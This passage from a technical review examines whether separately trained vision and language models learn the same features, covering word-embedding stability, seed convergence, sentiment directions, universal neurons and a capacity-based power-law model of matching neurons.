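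Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions reflect the structure of the visual world. If so, they should resemble representations in animals that see the same world. Models with more universal dimensions predicted neural activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques more accurately (a correlation of 0.74 across models). They were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (a correlation of 0.76). To test whether the universal dimensions themselves were responsible, Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42% of people's choices and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is consistent but small enough that model-specific dimensions can't be dismissed as noise.

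### How shared edge detectors fit with shared concepts

Li and colleagues found edge and colour detectors among the most reliable features, while Mahner and colleagues found that colour and texture were not what universal dimensions had in common. The obvious difference is that edge detectors belong to the first layer, while Mahner and colleagues' dimensions come from the penultimate layer, after the network has combined edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Keeping low-level details in a standard form there would do little to help a network recognise objects.

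Mahner and colleagues checked the effect of depth by repeating their analysis at three earlier points in each model. Depths in the table are fractions of the way through a network's processing blocks. "Semantic content" is the share of raters who saw a common concept, whether or not they also saw a common appearance, and "interpretability" is the share who saw any common property.

| Depth | Average universality | Correlation of universality with semantic content | Correlation of universality with interpretability |
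|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0.1) | 0.377 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Middle (0.5) | 0.349 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Late (0.9) | 0.243 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Average universality falls with depth, much as eigenvector sharing declines in Guth and Ménard's study. Mahner and colleagues caution that the averages are not strictly comparable, because they scored each depth against its own set of dimensions. Still, the decline agrees with the earlier studies, even though those used quite different methods.

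The link between universality and concepts is much weaker in the early layers. Raters labelled only 3% of dimensions there as purely conceptual and 14% as both conceptual and visual. Universality had no relationship with the purely conceptual label (0.02) and a modest one with the mixed label (0.29). Because so few early dimensions are conceptual, most of those shared across networks can't be, and many could be edge and colour detectors.

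The method would probably not pick out edge detectors as such, because it describes how whole photographs relate to each other, while an edge detector responds to a small patch. Photographs of very different things can all contain 45-degree edges, and a rater looking at 64 of them would have trouble naming what they have in common. The early measurements also come from a tenth of the way through each model, which in a deep network is several blocks past the first layer.

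## Language models: common words, rare words and sentiment

The effect of frequency is easier to study in text than in photographs, because a word's occurrences in a training corpus can be counted without relying on a dictionary or on how a network represents the word. Studies that use such counts mostly find that common words are represented more consistently across training runs than rare ones, but they disagree about how much of this is due to frequency itself.

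### Word vectors from repeated training

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, usually with a few hundred numbers. Methods such as word2vec learn these vectors from the words that appear near each word, so words used in similar contexts end up close together. Two word2vec runs have different coordinates, as separately trained networks do, so researchers can't directly compare a word's vectors from the two runs.

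Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, compared each word's neighbours instead. They defined the stability of a word $w$ between two embeddings $A$ and $B$ as

$$\mathrm{stability}(w) = \frac{|N_A(w) \cap N_B(w)|}{10}$$

where $N_A(w)$ is the set of ten words closest to $w$ in $A$, by cosine similarity. In three word2vec runs on arts coverage from the *New York Times*, the neighbours of "international" always included "metropolitan" and "national", but only one run included "glimmerglass", the name of an opera festival. On average, two runs shared four of the ten neighbours, a stability of 40%.

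Comparing words across runs avoids the matching problem, because "international" in run A corresponds to "international" in run B. But a word's score also depends on its neighbours, so a word can stay in place and still look unstable if the words around it move.

Wendlandt and colleagues trained word2vec ten times on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, and plotted stability against word frequency. Rare words tended to have low stability and very common words high stability. Words of medium frequency varied widely in stability, and even words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable.

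To find out what else affected stability, they measured it for 2,521 words across seven corpora: five sections of the *New York Times*, the five sections combined, and proceedings of the European Parliament. They used three algorithms: word2vec; GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together; and PPMI, which compresses a table of such counts and involves no randomness. They then used linear regression to predict each word's stability from properties of the word, the texts and the algorithms.

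The full regression explained 30.1% of the variance in stability. Without the frequency measures, it still explained 30.1%, and raw frequency alone explained only 0.8%. Wendlandt and colleagues concluded that frequency is not a major factor, but not a negligible one.

How far into the training text a word first appears had the largest weights in the regression, and words that first appeared later were less stable. Stability also varied by part of speech, averaging 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns, 25% for prepositions and similar words, and 22% for punctuation marks. Two embeddings agreed more when they were trained on the same kind of text, and GloVe was the most stable algorithm overall. On the Penn Treebank, stability varied substantially with word frequency for word2vec but stayed fairly constant for GloVe, so the relationship between frequency and stability can depend on the algorithm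 even when the text is the same.

### The dispute over frequency

Frequency probably matters more than the regression suggests. One reason is that common words tend to appear early, so a word's first appearance largely reflects its frequency. In an example from Wendlandt and colleagues, "international" occurs 106 times in the arts corpus and first appears 1.02% of the way through. In the parliamentary corpus it occurs 669 times and first appears 0.15% of the way through. If the occurrences fell at random, we would expect first appearances at about 0.93% and 0.15%. Dropping frequency weakens the regression so little partly because first appearance carries much of the same information.

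A bigger problem is that the regression mostly measures how well frequency predicts agreement between different texts and algorithms, rather than between seeds. Seven corpora, three algorithms and five vector lengths make 105 set-ups, and pairing every set-up with every set-up for each of the 2,521 words gives exactly the regression's 27,794,025 data points. Only about 1% of these pairs have the same corpus, algorithm and vector length on both sides. The regression also includes only words that occur in all seven corpora, which leaves out most rare words.

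Lee and Sun (2019), in *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on the same 348,566 medical abstracts. They measured the stability of 25,491 medical concepts by counting the neighbours each concept kept in all three runs. Most concepts with more than 1,000 occurrences had a stability above 0.5, while stability ranged from 0 to 1 for concepts with fewer than 100 occurrences. "Anaesthesia procedure" occurred 10,377 times and "knee joint operation" only 32 times, but both had a stability of 0.8.

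Lee and Sun found a correlation of 0.19 or 0.20 between frequency and stability, depending on how they prepared the text. This probably understates the relationship, because they correlated stability with raw counts. Most concepts are rare and a few are extremely common, so a straight line fits poorly if stability levels off at high frequencies.

Lee and Sun propose that what matters more is how noisy a word's contexts are. They measure this by normalised entropy:

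$$H(w) = -\frac{1}{\log |C_w|}\sum_{c \in C_w} P(c)\log P(c)$$

$C_w$ is the set of words that occur near $w$, and $P(c)$ is the share of those occurrences that belong to the word $c$. $H$ is 1 if all the context words are equally common and lower if a few dominate. The correlation between $H$ and stability was −0.59 or −0.48, depending on how the text was prepared, and −0.54 or −0.37 among concepts with fewer than 100 occurrences. A rare concept can therefore be stable if it always appears in the same context, as knee operations presumably do. Prepositions and punctuation can appear next to almost any word, which might explain why Wendlandt and colleagues found them so unstable even though they are very common.

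Normalised entropy isn't fully independent of frequency, though. If a word occurs only a few times, most of its context words appear just once, which pushes $H$ toward 1 however coherent the word's meaning is. Some of the apparent effect of noisy contexts may therefore be due to rarity.

Unstable embeddings of rare words have already complicated research on how language changes. As Rettenmeier (2020) recounts in *Word Embeddings*, one group reported that rarer words change meaning faster over the decades, and another replied that this was an artefact of the instability. Rettenmeier averaged embeddings over several runs to reduce the noise and concluded that the original finding holds. Studies of rare features in neural networks need a noise ceiling for the same reason.

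### Next-token predictions from different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied how changing only the random seed affects a language model's predictions. They compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size, at checkpoints throughout training. The test text was a sample of 4,662 tokens from the Pile.

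Given a context $c$, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token $s$. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how far two models' probabilities $p$ and $q$ differ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(s \mid c)}{q(s \mid c)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over contexts, then negated the average so that higher values mean more agreement, and called the result convergence.

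Convergence went through four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Each token's overall frequency, mostly ignoring context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Tokens that fit the context, in ways that differ by seed |
| 2,000 onward | Rises slowly in larger models | Tokens that fit the context, with growing use of earlier text |

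The models' prediction error fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 separately trained models became better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. The final phase starts at about the same time as induction heads form. These are components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but they didn't test this by removing them.

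Model size mainly affected the last phase. Larger models became more alike again, and did so faster, while the smallest agreed about as much at the end of training as at the start.

Agreement rose with the frequency of the next token. For common tokens, it levelled off at a fairly high value after step 256. For rare tokens, it fell sharply and ended lower than before training. Agreement was also higher for function words, such as determiners, pronouns and prepositions, than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Verbs generally converged more than nouns, whose final agreement was no higher than at the start.

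Function words are also common, so Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included frequency, part of speech and model size. From about step 256, the coefficient on the logarithm of frequency was around 0.05. If the logarithm is natural, a token ten times as common as another would have a divergence about 0.12 lower, and one a thousand times as common about 0.35 lower. This effect is substantial, because tokens in the middle of their ranking had a divergence of about 0.41. But divergences across the whole ranking ranged from 0.01 to 2.87, so frequency leaves a lot of the variation unexplained.

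Part of the frequency coefficient may reflect predictability, because common tokens are often easy to predict and the regression didn't include predictability. The models agreed most closely on fragments such as "ptions" and "ied", which aren't especially common but are easy to predict from the letters before them. Agreement was among the lowest on "LEY" and "äll". Agreement was strong for tokens that the trained models predicted with near certainty, but it differed little between tokens of moderate and low predictability.

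The frequency counts may also be rough. The main text says they come from the Pile's validation set, but the appendix says they come from the sample used to test the models. In a sample of 4,662 tokens, a moderately rare token and an extremely rare one would usually both appear once.

### Why matching predictions do not imply matching features

Before training, two small Pythia models with different seeds have unrelated random weights, but their predictions still agree fairly well because both give every token nearly the same probability. If the smallest models end training at a similar level of agreement, we can't tell from this agreement whether they have learned any of the same features.

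There is also a mathematical reason for caution. A language model's last step compares its final activation vector $f(x)$ with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

If two models have exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's, so every direction in one final layer has a counterpart in the other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this is no longer guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

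Their proof builds a second model from the first by swapping the vectors $g(y)$ among the tokens, then moving each input's activation so that it makes the same angle with the vector of its most likely token as before. Both models then have the same most likely token for every input. Lengthening all the token vectors pushes the probability of that token toward 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between them shrinks toward zero. But the lengthening does not change the activations, and for some swaps no linear map relates one model's activations to the other's.

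This construction applies most directly to tokens that both models predict with near certainty, which is where Fehlauer and colleagues found the strongest agreement. The effect also occurs in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that some had substantially different representations despite performing about equally well. Even when two models make identical predictions, the theorem constrains only their final activations, which they could reach through different features in earlier layers.

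Disagreement in predictions doesn't show that features differ, either. Two models with identical internal directions can have a KL divergence above zero because one is more confident. The frequency gradient that Fehlauer and colleagues found is therefore good evidence about how models behave, but it doesn't establish that features for common tokens recur more than features for rare ones.

### Sentiment scores agree across providers

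Every language model probably learns a feature for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, because it matters in so many kinds of text. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had models from seven providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, score 1,946 earnings calls by large US companies. Each model received the same definition of sentiment and the same scale. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.85 for sentiment, the highest of the thirteen measures in the study, compared with 0.32 for integrity.

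They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the seven scores that captures the most variation. The first component captured 85%, and its weights on the seven models ranged from 0.36 to 0.39, close to the 0.38 each would have if all were equal. This adds little to the correlations, because if every pair of models had a correlation of 0.85, the weights would be equal and the first component would capture 87%.

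The models differed more in how they justified their scores. The average similarity between their written explanations of sentiment was 0.69, on a scale where 1 is identical. These explanations are also outputs, and may not describe how a model arrived at its score. Still, the gap between 0.85 and 0.69 suggests that models can agree on a score while emphasising different parts of a text.

### Finding a sentiment direction in each model

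The 2017 paper *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* described a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a language model, and it made the idea of a sentiment feature well known. Because the neuron was found in one network, it is not evidence that sentiment features recur across networks.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment directions rather than neurons in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The simplest of their five methods takes the difference between a model's average activations on positive words and on negative words. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from the five methods had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other and at most 0.02 with a random direction.

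Tigges and colleagues also took pairs of phrases from film reviews and, in Pythia-1.4B, swapped only the part of the activations that lay along the sentiment direction. With their most effective method, this reversed the model's judgement in 53.5% of cases, which is strong evidence that the direction affects that model's output. But the cosines compare methods within GPT-2 small, so they don't measure whether two models have the same direction.

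Several later studies have the same limitation. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) identified directions for positive and negative emotion in two open models, in the early layers of one and the late layers of the other. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls a sentiment axis "universal" in the sense that different languages share it. Within each of three models, the cosines between English, Chinese, Javanese and other languages are mostly above 0.93.

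Finding a direction for a concept in each model is fairly weak evidence of a shared feature, because researchers who look for such a direction will often find one. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, applied one method to 20 further concepts, including urgency and sarcasm, and found a usable direction for each.

### Comparing sentiment directions between models

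Radwan and colleagues also compared models with each other. They wrote nine short stories, each evoking a different emotional state, and generated 50 paraphrases of each. For each of 14 language models, they averaged the activations for each story and found the direction along which the nine averages varied most. They call this direction the valence axis. In psychology, valence means how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is.

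Among six sizes of the Qwen3 model, the average agreement between axes was 0.995. Between Qwen3 and the other families it was 0.585, with a standard deviation of 0.289. The paper describes these figures as both correlations and cosines, but the Qwen3 models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between their axes can't be computed directly. The figures probably compare the scores of the same texts on two axes, such as the descriptions of 28 emotional videos used elsewhere in the study. If so, the agreement is real but easy to achieve, because the videos were chosen to evoke clearly different emotions.

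The Qwen3 models are also closely related, so comparisons between families are more informative about independent training. Results from those comparisons vary widely, mostly because of three older, small models. One is Pythia-1.4B, whose axis had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's ratings of the videos. However, Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in the same model that could be used to reverse its judgements. Radwan and colleagues took their axis from the second-to-last layer, while Tigges and colleagues found that directions from the middle layers generalised best. Pythia's low correlation may therefore reflect how the axis was extracted rather than a missing feature.

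Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 21 emotional states from each of twelve models. To avoid the problem of different coordinates, Jeong calculated the cosine between every pair of states within each model and compared the resulting tables across models. Among five model families, the rank correlations were between 0.74 and 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B was an outlier at about 0.20, but its activations nearly all pointed in the same direction, which makes cosines unreliable.

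The extraction method affected the geometry of the vectors more than the choice of model did. Jeong normally extracted the vectors while a model read passages about an emotion. Extracting them while the model wrote about the emotion gave a very different geometry. The correlation between the two methods was only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. High agreement between models therefore depends on using the same method for all of them.

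A more demanding test is to move a direction from one model to another and check that it still works. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) did this with emotion vectors from models that handle both text and images. After the researchers aligned the models' coordinates, vectors from one model could steer another, and valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) aligned more reliably than arousal (how intense it is). *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that directions for other concepts kept much of their steering effect when moved between language models with a fitted rotation.

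These comparisons make it likely that many language models share something like a sentiment direction. The agreement between families is more notable because the models differ in design, size and training data, not just in random seed. But the comparisons can't show whether common features recur more than rare ones, because sentiment is common in all the text these models learn from. Testing that would require the same comparison for concepts that range from common to rare.

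## Neurons that match across language models, and how often they fire

Comparing all the neurons of several models covers a much wider range of features than searching for one concept such as sentiment, because neurons respond to things as different as commas and places in Japan. In small language models, only about 1% to 5% of neurons have a close counterpart in copies trained from other random seeds. Those neurons fire less often than the others in their layer, which seems to contradict the expectation that common features recur more than rare ones. This is probably because neurons that fire often tend to mix many features, so a neuron's firing rate is a poor measure of how common any one of its features is.

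### Correlating every pair of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues carried out the first large test on language models. They used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random seeds. For each size, they ran the copies on 100 million tokens from the Pile and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four, whatever its layer. They then calculated each neuron's excess correlation:

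$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{\,m}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of four other copies, and $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of copy $m$. The barred term is the chance correlation, measured after a random rotation has mixed copy $m$'s neurons. If networks did not tend to align features with individual neurons, the mixtures would match about as well as the neurons do, and the excess would be close to zero. A neuron whose best matches average 0.75 among the other copies' neurons and 0.20 among the mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.55.

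Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. By this rule, 1.23% of neurons are universal in GPT-2 medium, 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. A neuron that matches well in one copy usually matches about as well in the others. In GPT-2 medium, a neuron's best correlation in the most similar copy was on average only 0.049 higher than in the least similar one.

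The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. Three-quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6, so each step of 0.1 roughly halved the share. Most of the matching developed early, with 4.74% of neurons already passing 0.5 a quarter of the way through training. Over 80% of neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at later ones.

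### What universal neurons respond to

To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token by a simple property, such as whether it contains a digit. For a neuron with activations $v$ and a property $y$ that holds for a share $q$ of tokens, the score is

$$1 - \frac{(1-q)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + q\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

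The fraction is the share of the neuron's variance that remains once we know which tokens have the property. A score of 1 means the property fully determines the activation, and a score of 0 means it explains none of the variance.

The most common family was unigram neurons, which fire on a particular word or piece of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one universal neuron. Other neurons fire according to the previous token (for example, after a comma) or according to the position in the text, whatever the token is. Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms. Semantic neurons respond to topics and contexts, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada.

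In later layers, almost all the universal neurons have a clear effect on the model's output. Some raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others lower the probability of such a set, or raise the probability of one part of the vocabulary and lower that of the rest.

Many of these properties, such as commas, plurals and individual letters, are very common in text, but others, such as places in Canada, are much rarer. The families therefore provide no evidence that universal neurons specialise in rare concepts, even though these neurons fire relatively rarely.

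### Why universal neurons fire less often

Gurnee and colleagues measured activation frequency as the share of tokens on which a neuron's weighted sum is above zero. Universal neurons typically activate less often than other neurons in the same layer, and have larger weights and a strongly negative input bias, which keeps them inactive unless the input is a good match. If each neuron stood for one feature and common features recurred more than rare ones, we would expect universal neurons to activate more often than others.

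The weighted sums of universal neurons also have high skew, which measures asymmetry, and high kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. Most non-universal neurons have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the same as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. These figures are not entirely separate evidence from firing frequency, because neurons that seldom fire tend to have high skew and kurtosis. For example, a neuron that is silent on 99% of tokens and fires at a fixed strength on the other 1% has a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98.

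We would expect the activations of a neuron that mixes many features to follow a Gaussian distribution, since the sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately Gaussian. Such a neuron can fire often even if none of its features is common, because many features can activate it. It is also unlikely to have a counterpart in another network, because that network can store the same features in different combinations.

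A simplified example shows how this could reverse the gradient. Suppose text contains ten common concepts, each present on 2% of tokens, and 1,000 rare ones, each present on 0.1%. Two networks each have a separate neuron for every common concept and divide the rare concepts at random among five mixed neurons, 200 to each. If the concepts occur independently, at least one of a mixed neuron's 200 concepts is present on $1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$ of tokens. A mixed neuron in one network shares about 40 of its 200 concepts with each mixed neuron in the other, so if all the concepts contribute equally, the correlation between two such neurons is about 0.2.

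| | Frequency of each concept | Concepts per neuron | Frequency of the neuron | Correlation with counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common concepts | 2% | 1 | 2% | Near 1 |
| Rare concepts | 0.1% | 200 | 18% | About 0.2 |

Only the common concepts recur as neurons across models, but the neurons that recur fire a ninth as often as those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure how often the concepts themselves occur, so we can't tell whether real networks follow this pattern. Their finding is compatible with common concepts recurring across networks more often than rare ones, less often, or equally often.

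Separate evidence suggests that mixing several variables makes a neuron harder to match. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scored neurons on how well they isolate a single underlying variable, then found each one's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another network. Among four image networks, neurons that isolated a variable better had closer counterparts in all twelve directed comparisons. The same relationship appeared between two macaques' brains and, more weakly, among GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. The language-model test used the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, so it covered few very rare concepts.

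Mixing may not explain every neuron that fires often. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons with a very high activation frequency have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron reads a signal from the residual stream and subtracts some of it. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlation. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they do not fully understand. Some frequent neurons might therefore lack counterparts because of their function.

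Neurons that match across models could also hide a difference in how often common and rare features recur. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find many near-duplicates among the universal neurons of a single network. One explanation they suggest is that the duplicates respond alike to common features, while each also responds to a different set of rarer ones. Very few of these neurons have nearly identical weights, which fits this explanation but also fits another they suggest, that the network averages several noisy copies of the same feature.

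The same thing could happen between networks. A correlation of 0.5 means one neuron's activations account for only 25% of the variance in the other's. Two neurons can therefore match on a common word and differ in almost everything else that activates them.

### Matching neurons in larger models

GPT-2 medium has nearly three times as many neurons as GPT-2 small but fewer universal ones, roughly 1,200 compared with 1,500. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become scarcer as models grow. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but fewer than a third as many universal ones, so size can't be the only factor.

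Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied the effect of model size directly, in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They looked for matching neurons, called Rosetta neurons after an earlier paper. That paper, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), compared image generators with image recognition models and typically found about 50 shared concepts. These included object parts, such as heads and hands, and simpler properties, such as contours and shading. The 2023 study also found a risk in matching neurons by correlation. One pair fired where a dog's tongue would normally be, even though the tongue wasn't visible.

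For the larger study, Dravid and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour matching. A neuron $u$ in model A matches a neuron $v$ in model B only if $v$ is the neuron in B most correlated with $u$, and $u$ is the neuron in A most correlated with $v$. They compared language models of similar size from different families, drawing on four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5). Because the families split text into tokens differently, they averaged activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models shared. They used about 10 million tokens from the Pile.

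For vision, they generated 50,000 images with image-generating models and ran recognition models on the same images. When they tested two recognition models, generated images gave about 93% as many neuron matches as real images did, and most of the matches were the same.

In both language and vision, the number of matched neurons $R$ followed a power law in the average number of neurons per model $N$:

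$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{R}{N} = cN^{\alpha-1}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Because it is positive but below 1, larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of matched neurons would grow about 10.5-fold over that range, and their share would fall to about a fifth of its starting value. The share would fall to about a seventh with an exponent of 0.5, and to just under a third with 0.7.

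The power laws fit closely, with $R^2$ values around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points. One exception to the pattern is DINOv3, a family of vision models that showed no consistent growth in matched neurons, unlike its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's training pushes its intermediate representations to keep some of their earlier statistics, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how its neurons store features.

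### How far the matching rule could explain the result

The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so two neurons that are only weakly related can count as a match. If two models had the same number of neurons and the correlations between them were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour by chance.

Dravid and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they applied the same procedure to untrained networks and found few matches, with no consistent growth as the networks got larger. Second, they shuffled the text positions or image patches for one model in each pair of trained networks, which preserves how often and how strongly each neuron fires but destroys any shared response to the input. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no consistent growth. The trend therefore depends on neurons in trained networks responding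 to the same inputs.

These controls do not show that every match is close. Two mixed neurons that respond to a few of the same features can be each other's nearest neighbours simply because neither has a closer match, and shuffling removes this weak similarity as well as strong similarity. But Dravid and colleagues also tried a looser criterion, counting a pair as a match when each neuron was among the other's $k$ most correlated neurons. Larger values of $k$ gave more matches and similar exponents.

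Like one-to-one matching, the rule may undercount shared features that have more duplicate neurons in one model than in the other. If larger models contain more duplicates, this could explain some of the falling share. Gurnee and colleagues' rule can count every duplicate because it doesn't require the match to be mutual. This difference and their threshold make it hard to compare their percentages with Dravid and colleagues' results.

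Dravid and colleagues also compared different model families, and did not retrain any of the models from new seeds. Without retrained copies to set a noise ceiling, we can't tell how much of the fall in the share of matching neurons comes from differences between families. Two copies of the same large model might also share a smaller fraction of their neurons than two copies of a small one.

### A model of importance and limited capacity

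Dravid and colleagues propose that the power law arises because networks give their most important features cleaner neurons. They build on earlier work on superposition, such as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which analysed how a small network should divide a fixed capacity among features based on how important and how rare they are.

Elhage and colleagues had also seen this kind of division in a toy network with five neurons. When every feature was present on at least half of the inputs, each neuron represented one feature. When features were present on 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important each had a dedicated neuron, and three others shared the remaining two. At 12%, only one neuron still represented a single feature. Within each experiment, all features were equally frequent, so importance determined which ones had a dedicated neuron.

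Dravid and colleagues' model begins by ranking features from most to least important. A feature's importance is how much the network gains from representing it cleanly, and it falls with rank $r$ as

$$w_r = C r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

With $\beta = 2$, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. The model assumes that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features have to share neurons.

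The next ingredient is an isolation score $s_r$, which measures how cleanly the best neuron for feature $r$ represents it:

$$s_r = \frac{\text{variance due to feature } r}{\text{variance due to other features} + \text{noise}}$$

A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three-quarters of the neuron's variance.

The benefit of isolating a feature has diminishing returns. If everything is Gaussian, a neuron with isolation $s_r$ reduces the uncertainty about its feature by an amount proportional to $\log(1+s_r)$. Going from 0 to 1 is then worth as much as going from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7. Isolation also has a cost, because the total variance of the activations is limited and the noise never falls to zero. Together these limits give a budget proportional to the number of neurons $N$. The network's problem is therefore

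$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same amount $\lambda$ for every feature that receives any. Otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. Setting the derivative of the benefit equal to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{C r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \lambda$$

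Let $r_0$ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Then $\lambda = C r_0^{-\beta}$, and substituting this back gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad \text{for } r \ge r_0$$

Features beyond $r_0$ still exist in the network, but only mixed together with others. To find $r_0$, Dravid and colleagues treat rank as continuous and add up the isolation of all the features until it uses the whole budget:

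$$\int_1^{r_0} s_r\,dr = \frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1 = \kappa N$$

For large networks the $r_0^{\beta}$ term dominates, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$.

The last step is to relate isolation to matching. Suppose that two networks isolate a feature equally well but mix different other features into its neuron. The correlation between the two neurons is then $s_r/(1+s_r)$, or 0.75 for an isolation of 3. If a match requires an isolation of at least $\tau$, the lowest-ranked feature that still matches is

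$$r_{\tau} = \frac{r_0}{(1+\tau)^{1/\beta}}$$

The number of matched neurons therefore also grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. Since $\beta$ is greater than 1, it grows more slowly than the network.

When $\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, the budget equation becomes $N = (r_0 - 1)^2$, so $r_0 = 1 + \sqrt{N}$, and features match down to rank $r_0/2$.

| Neurons | Matched neurons | Matched share | Isolation of 10th feature | Isolation of 200th feature |
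|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.50% | 101 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 0.25% | 403 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 10,019 | 24 |

A network with 100 times as many neurons has ten times as many matches, so the fraction of its neurons that match is a tenth as large. The 200th feature is fully mixed in the smallest network but has a clean neuron in the largest, where the features that were already clean are also much cleaner.

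### What the model leaves open

The model explains how such a power law could arise, but it doesn't predict the exponent. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2, and Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ independently. In their simulations, the matching procedure recovered exponents close to $1/\beta$, but they built the simulated networks to have the isolation scores that the theory predicts. The simulations therefore test the step from isolation to matching, but don't show whether training produces those scores in real networks.

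The model also assumes that both networks have the same features in the same order of importance, so it can't be evidence that separately trained networks share features. Under this assumption, a neuron can lack a counterpart even though both networks have every feature it responds to. Limited capacity alone would be enough to make many neurons look specific to one network.

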